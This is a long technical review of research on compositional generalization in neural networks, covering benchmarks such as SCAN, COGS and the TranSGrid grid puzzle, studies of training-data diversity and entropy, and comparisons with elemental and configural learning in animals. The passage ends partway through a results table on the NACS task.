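These gains were uneven. *ReCOGS* reports that the improved network scored 95% on COGS's lexical tests but 0% on each of the three structural tests. On CFQ's calculated splits, Csordás and colleagues raised the average score from 19% to 20%.

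Csordás and colleagues' results on SCAN's length split show how much can depend on a small change in the data. The best network scored 20% when training examples had at most 22 actions, as in the original split, and 100% when the limit was 26. By their count, 80% of the original test commands contain a word combination that the split keeps out of training. Better settings could solve the problem of length but could not supply these missing combinations.

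### An easy and a hard task in COGS

Jabbar and colleagues compared two COGS tasks to find out why the same network does very well on some parts of the benchmark and very badly on others. In the easy task, names such as "Paula" appear in training only by themselves, and the test puts them in sentences such as "Paula painted a cake". In the hard task, prepositional phrases appear in training only in objects, as in "Emma ate the cake on the table", and the test puts them in subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned". A Transformer trained from scratch scored 98% on the easy task and 0% on the hard one.

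They argue that the easy task requires only one inference, that "Paula" is a name. Many other names appear in training as both subjects and objects, so the network has already learned to handle names in both positions. For the hard task, the training data gives no evidence that a prepositional phrase can occur in a subject, so a learner relying only on this data might reasonably conclude that it can't.

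To check this, Jabbar and colleagues changed the evidence in the training data, using the ReCOGS version for the tests with names:

| Change to the training data | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paula" gets a logical form like a verb's | "Paula" as subject | 92% | 3% |
| "Paula" gets a logical form like a verb's | "Paula" as object | 81% | 19% |
| No name ever appears as a subject | "Paula" as subject | 92% | 22% |
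| No name ever appears as a subject | "Paula" as object | 81% | 40% |
| Phrases with "beside" appear in subjects | Prepositional phrases in subjects | 4% | 87% |

The first four rows show that success on the easy task depended on two clues, the form of the word's translation and the behavior of other names. In the last row, the network still never saw phrases with "in" or "on" in subjects during training, but it could usually handle the test once it had seen "beside" there.

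This last result shows that missing evidence was the obstacle, but not that the network can move a structure to a new position by itself. Once the training data includes "beside" in subjects, the network only has to learn that "in" and "on" behave like "beside", which is lexical generalization.

Kim and Linzen themselves warned that this test may be harder than anything people face. In a collection of speech addressed to children, they counted 13 statements with a prepositional phrase in the subject and over 100 with one in the object. The COGS training data has no examples with one in the subject.

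### Type diversity

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, also attribute the failures to the training data, but they reject the conclusion that structural tests are unfair. They argue that Geiger and colleagues treated a sufficient condition for fairness as a necessary one, when training data may support a rule in other ways. They also point out that people easily understand a sentence whose subject is a long description they have never encountered in that form, so it is reasonable to ask the same of a network. Even when they read Geiger and colleagues' definition loosely, counting a new word as fair if its logical form has a familiar shape, all three of COGS's structural tests would be unfair.

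#### More verbs in SCAN

In SCAN's add-jump split, the training set contains only three ordinary verbs besides "jump", so the network has few examples to teach it that all verbs behave alike. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) added verbs such as "swim" and "clap" that follow the same rules. They kept the training set no larger than the original and still showed "jump" only by itself, in a single example. As the number of verbs grew, both Transformers and LSTMs approached a perfect score on the original test.

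The method also worked for several new verbs at once. With 100 practiced verbs and ten held out, the best Transformer scored 94.5%. The network's encoding of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs, which had not happened in Lake and Baroni's network. But the added verbs helped only if they appeared in enough combinations. Networks did poorly when 10% of the verbs had 500 composed examples each, 30% had ten each, and the rest had one each.

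Patel and colleagues also tested whether training on more varied data would help a network on ordinary SCAN. They trained a Transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, and then on ordinary SCAN. The network generalized very poorly when the second round of training could change all of it, but nearly perfectly when that round could change only the word encodings and the output layer. So the network had learned something from the varied data that also worked for a new verb, but further training of the whole network on ordinary SCAN undid the benefit.

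#### More kinds of noun phrase in COGS

Moisio and colleagues propose that phrase structures work like verbs. They define type diversity as the number of ways a grammar can build a phrase of a given type. "A cat" and "the mice" count as one way, a determiner with a noun, whereas "a cat on a mat" is another. Each verb counts separately, so by this definition Patel and colleagues had raised the type diversity of verbs. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three ways to build a noun phrase, which could explain why its lexical tests are so much easier than its structural ones.

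They tested this on the hard task with prepositional phrases, which still never appeared in subjects during training. They added other kinds of noun phrase step by step and trained 12 networks at each step. Each row below also includes the additions above it:

| Training data | Accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects |
|---|---|
| Simple noun phrases, and prepositional phrases in objects | 1.7% |
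| + phrases like "a dog eating a bone" in subjects | 6.2% |
| + phrases of that kind in objects | 16.8% |
| + adjectives | 26.0% |
| + relative clauses, as in "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| + plurals | 69.3% |
| + more verb tenses | 73.3% |
| + two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The amount of data does not explain the rise in accuracy. The additions also made the training set larger, so Moisio and colleagues tested size alone by enlarging the first set by 60% with more sentences of the old kinds, and accuracy did not improve. The extra verb tenses are another control, because they add variety to the sentences but no new kinds of noun phrase. Their effect on accuracy was well within the variation between training runs.

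The third row also helps to decide between this account and the one in *ReCOGS*, which holds that prepositional phrases in subjects are hard mainly because they put familiar symbols in unfamiliar positions. If that were the whole problem, phrases like "eating a bone" should help when they appear in subjects, and adding them to objects as well should make no difference. In a separate experiment with COGS's original notation, accuracy was 0.2% with these phrases only in subjects and 32.0% with them in both places. When both kinds of phrase occur in objects, the network can learn to treat them as the same type and apply what it learns about one to the other.

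The final figure needs some caution because the artificial phrases, such as "the dog a2 a deck", put a made-up word between two nouns and so are very close to "the dog on a deck". Their logical forms are also similar, although they use a different label. The 73.3% reached with ordinary English constructions is a better guide to what diversity alone can do.

#### Lexical and structural tests side by side

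Moisio and colleagues built 120 variants of SCAN with different numbers of verbs, of words that work like "opposite", and of instructions for rearranging three phrases. In each case, they held out all but one simple example of one item from training. Accuracy rose from about 0–3% with little diversity of the relevant type to about 60–90% with the most. The two structural tests were no harder than the lexical one.

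However, these structural tests are milder than the one in COGS. Each held-out structure has its own signal word, such as "opposite", so learning it resembles learning a new verb. Diversity can also lower accuracy when the dataset stays the same size. With 90 extra verbs, accuracy on "jump" fell from 93% to 76% as the number of other structures grew, probably because each verb then had fewer examples.

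The results conflict with Keysers and colleagues' finding that accuracy on CFQ falls as the combinations in training and test become more different. In the SCAN variants, added diversity increased this difference, and accuracy rose too. A larger difference can come from a harder test or from broader training data, and the measure does not distinguish between them.

On SLOG, a harder, structure-focused relative of COGS, changing both the diversity of the training data and the notation raised average accuracy from 27.7% to only 47.7%. On relative clauses in subjects, greater diversity raised accuracy from 0% to only 1.8%.

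### The entropy of the training data

The number of verbs matters, but so does how evenly they are distributed in the training data. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025) studied this in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, using a version of SCAN with eight verbs in which every command joins two phrases. In commands with "and", one verb, such as "jump", never appears in the first phrase during training but always appears there in the test. The same applies to the second phrase in commands with "after".

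Wold and colleagues varied the mix of verbs in the place where "jump" is allowed, and measured it by its entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of commands with the verb v in that position, and the sum runs over all the verbs. If the verb there is always "jump", H is 0. If all eight verbs are equally common, each has a share of 1/8 and H is 3 bits. When entropy is low, "jump" and the other verbs seldom appear in the same position, so the training data gives the network little evidence that they are interchangeable.

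Accuracy rose with entropy for a Transformer, a recurrent network and a convolutional network. All three did badly at 1 bit and well at 3 bits. Raising the number of different training commands from 3,000 to 6,000 made little difference to the Transformer's accuracy, and larger networks did no better.

Mixes of verbs with the same entropy can lead to different accuracy. At 2 bits, the Transformer scored close to 100% when all eight verbs appeared in the critical place and "jump" made up a little over 60% of the cases, but about 80% when only four verbs appeared there, all equally often.

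*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) also traces much of the variation in scores to the training data. One of the two main factors it identifies is how well the training examples cover the modules, or building blocks, that a task combines.

Wold and colleagues also tested a network designed to treat all verbs alike, and it solved the task at every level of entropy, including 0. So even the zero-entropy training set contained enough information for a network with that assumption built in. The ordinary networks had to learn this from the data. Wold and colleagues leave open whether any network could succeed at low entropy without the built-in assumption.

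### What this view concedes

More than one rule fits any finite set of examples, so every learner needs some tendency to prefer certain rules over others, which machine learning researchers call an inductive bias. The experiments with added verbs and noun phrases show that ordinary networks can acquire a suitable bias from varied data, but also that they started without it or had it only weakly. Patel and colleagues likewise describe the bias of standard networks as weaker than that of networks designed for these tasks.

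This is a large concession to the other side. A learner with a general rule for "twice" should do about as well with three verbs as with a hundred. A network whose accuracy rises with the number of verbs has not learned in that way, even if it ends up with the right answers. Moisio and colleagues also acknowledge that scores usually level off before 100%, and that their results do not show that Transformers would reach human-level generalization with diverse enough training data.

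It is harder than it looks to establish whether people learn from such limited evidence. Jabbar and colleagues discuss 2024 experiments in which Kim and Smolensky taught adults a small invented language. The participants saw adjectives attached only to the objects of sentences, then had to describe scenes that required an adjective on the subject. They produced the new pattern significantly more often than chance, which suggests that people can do what the hard COGS task requires.

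Jabbar and colleagues reply that these adults already knew English and had a lifetime of practice learning from a few examples, whereas the network began with nothing. Kim and Smolensky designed a second experiment to rule out help from English, but Jabbar and colleagues argue that it is unclear what the participants meant by the sentences they produced. They think it is too early to say whether networks generalize as people do.

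Missing evidence explains less well the failures of the meta-trained network that Willkomm and colleagues examined. The network failed on forms of rule it hadn't practiced, even when its study examples demonstrated them as often as rules it could handle. A defender could answer that training had taught the network that such forms don't occur, much as the training data in COGS suggest that "on the table" doesn't occur in subjects. That would explain the failure, but it would also mean that habits from training can override a rule plainly demonstrated in the input.

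## The view that these tests leave out the hardest part

SCAN commands state which actions to perform, but people often start with only a result in mind. Someone moving a sofa through a narrow doorway has to find the right series of turns, and every turn changes what the next one will do.

Qi and colleagues argue that finding such a series is a central part of systematic generalization and that SCAN and its relatives hardly test it. Their objection applies to high scores as well as low ones, so it doesn't depend on whether the networks or the training data cause the failures. To test the idea, they built a puzzle called TranSGrid, short for "transformation on a grid". Its actions interfere with one another, and the input shows only the starting position and the goal.

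### Deduction, induction and abduction

Qi and colleagues describe the missing part in terms of three kinds of reasoning, which they define for their puzzle as follows:

- **Deduction** is working out what the board will look like after a given action.
- **Induction** is discovering from examples how actions combine, for instance that a certain series of moves mostly cancels out, and using that pattern in new problems.
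- **Abduction** is inferring, from the starting board and the target board, a series of actions that leads from one to the other.

On this account, SCAN mainly tests deduction, because its linear composition and action-explicit goals leave little for the other two to do.

Philosophers use the three words somewhat differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), the conclusion of a deduction must be true if its premises are. Induction relies on observed frequencies, as when someone hears that 96% of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French and concludes that Louise, who is one, does too. Abduction is inference to the best explanation. If someone sees two friends jogging together after a bad falling-out, the best explanation may be that they made up. Charles Sanders Peirce, who coined the term, used it for an earlier stage of inquiry. According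 to the encyclopedia's *Peirce on Abduction*, he meant forming explanatory hypotheses, which deduction and induction then help to test.

Qi and colleagues' abduction is closer to Peirce's, because the solver has to come up with a candidate. AI researchers have also described planning as abduction, with the planner assuming whatever actions it needs to prove that it will reach the goal. But a TranSGrid solver doesn't have to find out which actions produced the target. Any series of actions that reaches the target is correct, and the solver can check a candidate with certainty. "Planning" or "search" would describe the task equally well.

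The puzzle also doesn't strictly require induction. The effect of any series of moves follows from the definitions of the individual actions, so a solver who knows those definitions could find a useful combination by trial and error, without having seen any examples. Learned patterns make the search much shorter, but since they aren't necessary, we can't tell from a low score alone which kind of reasoning failed.

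### The boards and the actions

Each problem shows two boards of six rows and six columns, with a digit from 0 to 9 in every cell. The solver must turn the first board into the second with ten types of atomic action:

| Actions | Effect |
|---|---|
| ROW_LEFT, ROW_RIGHT | shift the digits of one row by one place; the digit pushed off the edge returns at the other end |
| COL_UP, COL_DOWN | do the same within one column |
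| ROW_UP, ROW_DOWN | swap a whole row with the one above or below |
| COL_LEFT, COL_RIGHT | swap a whole column with the one to its left or right |
| BLOCK_CW, BLOCK_CCW | rotate a 2×2 block a quarter turn clockwise or counterclockwise |

The solver also has to say which row, column or block each action applies to. This gives 98 choices but only 86 different effects, because moving a row up, for example, does the same as moving the row above it down. There are 636,056 sequences of three effects and about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ sequences of up to nine.

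A program scores each answer by carrying out its actions on the starting board and comparing the result with the target. The answer doesn't have to match the reference solution or be as short as possible. The measure is therefore the solve rate, the share of problems where the actions reach the target, rather than exact-match accuracy as in SCAN.

### An example with overlapping blocks

Consider a small patch of the board, with 1 2 3 in the top row and 5 6 7 in the bottom row. The left block covers the first two columns and the right block covers the last two, so they share the middle column. Now rotate the left block clockwise, then the right one, and then undo the two rotations in the same order:

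| Action | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 2 3 | 5 6 7 |
| Left block clockwise | 5 1 3 | 6 2 7 |
| Right block clockwise | 5 2 1 | 6 7 3 |
| Left block counterclockwise | 2 7 1 | 5 6 3 |
| Right block counterclockwise | 2 1 3 | 5 7 6 |

The 1 and 2 have swapped places, and so have the 6 and 7. The 3 and 5 are back where they started.

Because the two blocks overlap, the second rotation moves some digits out of the left block and others into it, so the third action rotates a different set of digits from the first. If the blocks did not overlap, the third action would undo the first and the fourth would undo the second, returning the patch to its starting position. A solver who knows only that a rotation and its reverse cancel out would wrongly expect no change. Mathematicians call this pattern of moves a commutator, and people who solve Rubik's Cubes use it to move a few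 pieces without disturbing the rest.

The solver, however, sees two boards that differ only by two swapped pairs of neighbors. No single action produces that change, and nothing on the boards suggests that four rotations do. A solver has to search for the pattern unless they already know it and can recognize its result.

### How the test problems differ from the training problems

The double swap is one of 12 patterns that Qi and colleagues defined by hand and call induction rules. Each consists of three to five actions whose effects largely cancel, leaving only two to five cells changed. The first three actions of the example also form a rule by themselves, since they move the 1, 2, 3 and 7 but return the 5 and 6 to their places.

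To build a problem, a program chooses up to three rules, places them on the board, and adds random actions until the series has the intended length. It then shuffles the rules and the random actions, keeping each rule's actions together. The set has 4,800 problems, with 400 for each length from 1 to 12 and 1,200 for each number of rules from zero to three.

Qi and colleagues use the length of the reference solution to measure how much deduction a problem demands, and the number of rules to measure induction. Their measure of abduction is how well the boards hide the actions. They first count the cells that differ between the two boards and estimate how many random actions would usually change that many. Subtracting this estimate from the actual length gives a number H, which they convert to a score between 0 and 1:

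A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(H − 6)/2))

For example, a single random action changes about 7.2 cells on average, and four random actions change about 19. The double swap uses four actions but changes at most four cells, about as many as 0.6 random actions would. H is therefore about 3.4, and the score is about 0.22. Three double swaps in separate places would take 12 actions and change only 12 cells, for a score of about 0.89.

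Qi and colleagues trained seven Transformers from scratch, with between 0.96 million and 88 million weights. The 30 million training problems came from random series of one to nine actions, with more long series than short ones. The 12 rules could appear in these series only by chance. The ordinary test set contains 4,800 new problems made in the same random way, but from series of one to 12 actions.

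Qi and colleagues scored each network in two ways. With greedy decoding, the network gives one answer, choosing the most probable continuation at every step. With Top@8, beam search produces eight candidate answers, and the problem counts as solved if any of them works.

### The results

Under greedy decoding, the largest network solved 79.6% of the ordinary test problems but only 55.3% of the TranSGrid problems. Its TranSGrid solve rate fell from 95.9% at lengths 1 to 4 to 54.3% at lengths 5 to 8, and to 15.8% on what Qi and colleagues call the hard part, lengths 9 to 12. Top@8 raised the overall TranSGrid score to 61.6% and the score on the hard part to 21.3%.

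The 15.8% figure partly reflects length, because three quarters of the hard problems need more actions than any training example. So the more important comparison is between problems of the same length. The largest network solved 75% of the TranSGrid problems of lengths 1 to 8, but 97.7% of a separate set of random problems of lengths 1 to 9. Qi and colleagues found a substantial gap within the training range for all seven networks, and this gap can't come from having to produce longer answers than in training.

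They also found that the networks solved a smaller share of problems as the number of rules rose. Every network solved less than 40% of the problems with two rules, although only about a tenth of these exceed the training range of nine actions. This is weaker evidence, because two thirds of the problems without rules have only one or two actions, so part of the fall comes from length.

Larger networks did better, and their scores had not leveled off. When the network grew from 59 million to 88 million weights, the solve rate rose by only about one point on the ordinary test set, but by five points on TranSGrid and nine on problems of lengths 5 to 8. It is hard to predict from these results how a much larger network would do.

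#### Two easier versions

Qi and colleagues then put two of SCAN's simplifications back into the puzzle, one at a time. In the Decoupled version, the actions work on separate parts of the board, so they have little chance to interfere with one another. In the SCAN version, the network sees the same two boards as before but also receives all but the last action of the reference solution. It only has to produce the final action. The table gives solve rates in percent, first under greedy decoding and then under Top@8:

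| Weights in the network | Ordinary test | TranSGrid | Decoupled | SCAN version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 million | 25.8 / 36.4 | 16.1 / 20.3 | 23.2 / 46.8 | 32.7 / 62.0 |
| 7.45 million | 61.9 / 64.1 | 26.8 / 33.0 | 70.8 / 73.1 | 45.2 / 73.6 |
| 44.29 million | 73.9 / 75.2 | 37.7 / 47.9 | 75.9 / 77.0 | 60.8 / 72.8 |
| 88.43 million | 79.6 / 80.2 | 55.3 / 61.6 | 78.4 / 79.9 | 65.3 / 78.4 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that either simplification alone makes TranSGrid about as easy as the ordinary test set. They infer that linear composition largely removes the need for induction in a test, and that action-explicit goals largely remove the need for abduction. The numbers support one half of this conclusion more strongly than the other.

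### What separating the actions changes

The Decoupled version has a larger effect than its overall score suggests, because Qi and colleagues changed only the 3,600 problems of lengths 1 to 9 and left the 1,200 longer ones as they were. They don't report separate results for the two groups, but one can mostly work them out from the totals.

The largest network solved 3,764 of the 4,800 Decoupled problems under greedy decoding. On the original TranSGrid, it had solved only 252 of the problems with 9 to 12 actions. The unchanged Decoupled problems all come from that group, so they account for at most 252 of the 3,764. The network therefore solved at least 3,512 of the 3,600 changed problems, or about 98%.

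The same totals give the solve rate for the original versions of those problems. Even if the network solved all 3,600 changed problems, it must have solved at least 164 unchanged ones. That leaves at most 88 of its 252 hard successes for length 9. Adding the shorter problems gives a solve rate of 67% to 69% on the original problems of lengths 1 to 9. So separating the actions improved the solve rate by about 30 points, compared with 23 points in the overall scores.

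The difference is largest at length 9, where the network solved at most 22% of the original TranSGrid problems. It solved at least 79% of the length-9 problems in the separate random set, even if all its failures on that set were at that length.

These figures are good evidence that interactions make the puzzle much harder for these networks. But they don't show that the missing ability is induction, because separating the actions makes the problem easier in several ways. Each action leaves its own visible trace, which makes it easier to infer from the boards. The solver no longer has to track how one action changes the starting point for another. Order also stops mattering, so all 362,880 orderings of nine fully independent actions would be correct. By Qi and colleagues' definitions, the Decoupled version therefore requires less deduction and abduction as well as less induction, and they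 acknowledge that the three are closely linked in TranSGrid.

### What giving away the actions changes

The SCAN version provides weaker support. Under greedy decoding, the largest network solved 65.3% of the problems, 10 points more than on TranSGrid but 14 points less than on the ordinary test set. The five larger networks all scored well below their ordinary test results, and only the two smallest scored above theirs.

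The problems longer than nine actions don't explain this. The network solved 65.3% of the 4,800 problems, or 3,134. Even if all of those were within the training range of 1 to 9 actions, it would have solved only 87% of the problems of those lengths, compared with nearly 98% of random problems of the same lengths. I calculated this from the published totals because Qi and colleagues don't break down the SCAN version by length.

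The claim that scores return to the ordinary test level therefore depends on Top@8, where the largest network reached 78.4%. But eight attempts help more when only one action is missing. There are only 98 ways to write that action, so eight different random guesses would include a particular one about 8% of the time. Allowing eight candidates raised the largest network's score by 13 points in the SCAN version, but by less than one point on the ordinary test set. In many problems, the network ranked a correct final action among its eight best candidates but not first.

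Giving the network most of the answer also leaves it fewer chances to make a mistake. If it chose each of nine actions correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole series right only 63% of the time, compared with 95% if it only had to supply the ninth. Qi and colleagues reply that the network still has to work out the effects of all the actions it receives, so the shorter output is not the main reason for the improvement. But this argument doesn't separate the benefit of being given the actions from the benefit of having fewer decisions to make.

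The remaining failures suggest another explanation, that the networks lose track of the board. When all but one action is given, a solver only has to work out the board those actions produce and then find the single action that turns it into the target. Qi and colleagues would call most of this work deduction, which they believe existing tests already cover.

#### Keeping track of a hidden state

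An experiment with Rubik's Cubes shows how much this can matter. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers to write out the moves that solve a scrambled cube. As in TranSGrid, the input did not include the intermediate positions. Some networks learned only to predict the next move, while others also learned to predict the color of every square after each move.

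Gupta and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could read the cube's current position from a network's internal activity. The classifier was more accurate with networks that had practiced predicting the colors. These networks also solved more cubes after further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for solving cubes. On the standard cube, the classifier's accuracy correlated almost perfectly with the number of cubes a network solved, at 0.96 before reinforcement learning and 0.98 after.

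They also altered the networks' internal activity to represent a different cube. The next move then often suited that cube, especially in the networks trained to predict colors, which suggests that the networks were using their record of the position to choose moves.

This evidence comes from a different puzzle with a fixed goal, so it doesn't establish that poor tracking causes the failures on TranSGrid. Training the TranSGrid networks to predict the board after each action would test this directly. If their solve rates rose sharply without any new examples of the rules, Qi and colleagues would have to attribute less of the gap to induction and abduction.

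Even poor tracking can have more than one cause. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Freitas, 2026) found that a network trained on random walks through Manhattan represented streets and intersections, tracked its position and used the direction toward the goal. Others had concluded from the network's mistakes that it had no coherent map of the streets. Freitas traced those mistakes to interference between the representations of different intersections, which made the network lose track of its position. A TranSGrid network could similarly have learned how the actions work but fail to use that knowledge reliably, and solve rates alone can't distinguish this from not having learned it.

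### How often the training data contain the rules

The argument from researchers in the previous section who blame failures on the training data applies here too, because random series of actions seldom contain the carefully chosen patterns in TranSGrid. Qi and colleagues don't report how often the rules occur in training, but the expected numbers can be calculated from their description of how they generated the data.

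Each training action has a one-in-ten chance of being, say, a clockwise block rotation, and the block can be in 25 places, so the chance of a particular rotation in a particular place is 1/250. A rule made of three rotations fits on the board in 20 places, so the probability that three successive actions match it is 20 × (1/250)³, or about 1.3 in a million. The 30 million training series contain about 137 million stretches of three actions, so a given rule of this kind should occur as an unbroken run about 175 times.

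The four rotations of the double swap should occur only about 0.6 times in the training set, so the networks may never have seen them together. Rules with four row and column moves occur more often, around 200 times each, because a row or column can be in only six places. Each five-action rule should occur less than once.

The data demonstrate the rules even less clearly than these numbers suggest. The three rotations would be the entire problem in only about two of the 175 cases. In the others, further random actions change the board, so the rule's effect never appears by itself. Networks could still learn something from related patterns that these counts leave out, such as mirror images of a rule or runs with an unrelated action in the middle.

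On this reading, TranSGrid measures how well networks handle unfamiliar data at least as much as whether they can discover rules. Unlike the ordinary test problems, the TranSGrid problems do not come from the same random process as the training problems.

Two of Qi and colleagues' results count against explaining everything this way. First, the largest network did well on short problems that contain a rule. There are 669 such problems with three or four actions, and the network failed on only 65 of all the problems of lengths 1 to 4. Even if every failure was among the 669, it solved at least 90% of them. So a rule can be rare in training without being too hard for the network.

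Second, long Decoupled problems are also rare in random data. A row move and a column move always cross, so eight or nine random actions will almost never all be separate. The network still solved about 98% of the Decoupled problems within the training range, so it could handle an unusual arrangement of actions when their effects stayed separate.

The network seems to have trouble mainly with combining a rule with other rules or with several more actions. By the same kind of calculation, the training set probably contains no series with two of the 12 rules in unbroken form. The network had little chance to learn these patterns from the training data, even though one could call this a fair test of systematic generalization because the network has to combine them in a new way.

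A better test would train the networks on many examples of each rule but never on two rules in the same problem, then test them on problems that combine two. If they still failed, a lack of examples of the rules could not explain it. If they succeeded, the present gap would mostly reflect what the random data left out. Qi and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

#### Other puzzles learned from random moves

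Random training data can be enough even for a puzzle whose moves interact strongly. In *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube* (Takano, 2021), a program scrambles a solved cube with random moves, and a network learns to predict the last move from the resulting position. A second program solves cubes by repeatedly undoing the moves to which the network assigns the highest probability. It solved all 1,000 test cubes when it kept at least 128 candidate paths at each step.

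This network had important advantages over those in TranSGrid. It trained on about two billion scrambles, always had the same goal, and received the actual state of the cube after every move. The program calculated the effects of each move and kept track of alternative paths, so the network only had to predict which move to undo next. The TranSGrid networks had to produce a series of actions without receiving any of the boards in between, although beam search kept track of several series at once.

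*Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* (2026) reports a similar success on a puzzle in which the solver puts 20 items in order by swapping neighbors. The network saw about 10⁹ of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible arrangements during training but found a shortest solution for every arrangement in the test. The swaps overlap and so can affect one another, but the puzzle can be solved simply by swapping any two neighbors that are in the wrong order. TranSGrid has no comparable rule that always gives the next action. The difficulty of interacting actions therefore depends partly on whether a simple strategy lets the solver ignore the interactions.

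### Larger, pretrained models

All seven TranSGrid networks learned only from grid problems, and Qi and colleagues did not test a pretrained language model. Even the largest network is tiny by current standards, and it had to write its answer without first trying actions and checking the results. Language models that reason step by step can keep a written record of the board and reject a plan that doesn't work.

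The closest evidence comes from Rubik's Cubes. In *Cube Bench*, Anand and Shareghi (2025) tested seven pretrained models that accept both images and text. Accuracy dropped sharply as the cubes became more scrambled, and models that went off course rarely recovered. Some models could reconstruct the faces of a cube accurately but still chose poor moves. The models were from 2025, and the best did considerably better than the others.

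Newer systems can also solve such a puzzle by writing a program. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) prompted several models once each to write a Rubik's Cube solver without ready-made cube software. Both versions of Fugu and one of three other leading models wrote programs that solved all 300 test cubes, while the programs from the other two crashed. The successful models had to describe correctly how each move changes the cube and devise a search. The program then did the tracking and searching that the TranSGrid networks had to do internally, so solving TranSGrid this way would not show whether the model itself could find the actions.

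## Do the parts affect one another? Linear composition

SCAN's rules mostly leave the parts of a command alone. "And" joins two finished translations without changing either, and "twice" simply copies one. This makes it possible to count the actions in a long command without writing them out. Take "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", from the length split:

| Phrase | LTURN | RTURN | JUMP | WALK | Total |
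|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "jump around left" | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| the same with "twice" | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| "walk opposite right" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| the same with "thrice" | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| whole command | 8 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 25 |

If c(x) is the list of counts for a phrase x, then c(x and y) = c(x) + c(y), and c(x twice) = 2 × c(x). The direction "left" adds one LTURN to the verb's action, "opposite left" adds two, and "around left" adds four and multiplies the verb's action by four. SCAN is linear in the sense that each rule adds or multiplies by a fixed amount, whatever the phrase.

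Translation in SCAN is only approximately linear, because action counts ignore order. "Jump and walk" and "jump after walk" have the same action counts but different translations, JUMP WALK and WALK JUMP. Still, "after" only reverses the order of the two phrases' translations and leaves each one unchanged.

"Turn" is a more awkward case. A learner who knows that "turn left" means LTURN, and that "opposite left" puts two left turns before an action, might translate "turn opposite left" as three left turns and, by the same reasoning, "turn around left" as eight. The correct numbers are two and four, and Lake and Baroni wrote separate rules for these phrases. Those rules aren't needed if "turn" is a verb with an empty action, but the learner never sees that empty action by itself, because "turn" always comes with a direction.

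SCAN also has no state that one action changes and a later action depends on. An agent carrying out "jump left and walk" would walk to the left because it has already turned, but "walk" is still translated as WALK, as in any other command. Lake and Baroni note that separate turning actions make the rules much simpler than attaching a direction to each movement would. If the outputs were compass directions and the agent started facing north, "walk" alone would mean walking north, but in "jump left and walk" it would mean walking west. The learner would then have to keep track of how the first phrase had turned the agent. Solvers have to do this kind of tracking in TranSGrid, where rotated blocks can overlap.

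Qi and colleagues also class PCFG SET, HINT and gSCAN as mostly linear, although they grant that gSCAN's actions interact in simple ways. They find richer interactions in *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player makes and breaks the game's rules. But a model may fail this test because it misreads the cluttered picture.

### Elemental and configural learning

Qi and colleagues' own name for linear composition, "elemental composition", comes from research on how animals learn about combinations of signals. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, which *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* describes, each signal has its own strength as a predictor of reward. The strength of two signals together is the sum:

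V(AB) = V(A) + V(B)

Configural theories hold instead that animals learn a combination as a distinct stimulus, according to *Fruit flies can learn non-elemental olfactory discriminations*.

Negative patterning is the classic problem for linear composition. *Visual learning performance in free-flying honey bees* describes a version in which bees find sugar water at either of two visual stimuli shown alone, but plain water when the two appear together. If each stimulus has a strength of 1 and strengths add, the pair should have a strength of 2, and the bees should be keenest on the one display without sugar. Yet people and animals can learn such problems.

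A learner that adds up its signals can solve the reverse problem, positive patterning, where only the pair brings a reward. It responds when the total passes a threshold that neither signal reaches alone. *Olfactory learning without the mushroom bodies* compares positive patterning to the logical operation AND. It compares negative patterning to XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network with a single layer of adjustable weights can learn AND but not XOR.

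*Rapid expansion and visual specialisation of learning and memory centres* tested butterflies on a biconditional discrimination, which the sum rule cannot solve. The pairs AB and CD bring a reward, while AC and BD do not. Under the sum rule, the strengths of the two rewarded pairs add up to V(A) + V(B) + V(C) + V(D), and so do those of the two unrewarded pairs. So no choice of strengths can put both rewarded pairs above both unrewarded ones.

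Elemental theories can solve negative patterning by adding a "unique configural cue", an extra signal that exists only when A and B occur together, as *SSCC TD* explains. With strengths of 1 for A, 1 for B and −2 for the extra cue, the pair's strength is 0. But the learner has to encounter the pair to learn the −2, so for a new pair it can only add the strengths of the parts.

Neither theory describes people in every case. *Indicators of Early and Late Processing Reveal the Importance of Within-Trial-Time* reports four experiments in which early responses fitted a configural theory, while responses after more processing time fitted elemental ones. In this research the two terms describe learners, but Qi and colleagues apply "elemental" to tasks, so a person or network that does well on an elemental task need not be an elemental learner.

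### NACS, the reversed task

In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) noticed that because SCAN's structure is simple, each action in the output depends little on the others, and only on those in the same phrase, which has at most 24 actions. A network can even handle "thrice" by counting. It could therefore do well by moving a pointer through the command and translating piece by piece, without remembering what it has already produced.

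To test this, they used recurrent networks with attention, a mechanism that lets the decoder look back at individual words of the command. In half of these networks, they cut the connections that feed each output back into the decoder. If their analysis was right, the networks without these connections should still do well on SCAN.

They also reversed the task and called the result NACS. The network receives the actions and has to write a command that produces them. WALK JUMP, for example, can become "walk and jump" or "jump after walk". Both count as correct, because a program translates the answer back into actions and compares these with the input. The decoder needs access to its own first word to choose the right connective, because in this example "walk" has to be followed by "and", and "jump" by "after".

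The table gives accuracy in percent on SCAN and then on NACS. In the last column, the training data included eight composed "jump" commands:

| Network with attention | Random split | "Turn left" | "Jump" plus 8 commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent, intact | 100.0 / 99.8 | 81.1 / 44.1 | 89.2 / 43.7 |
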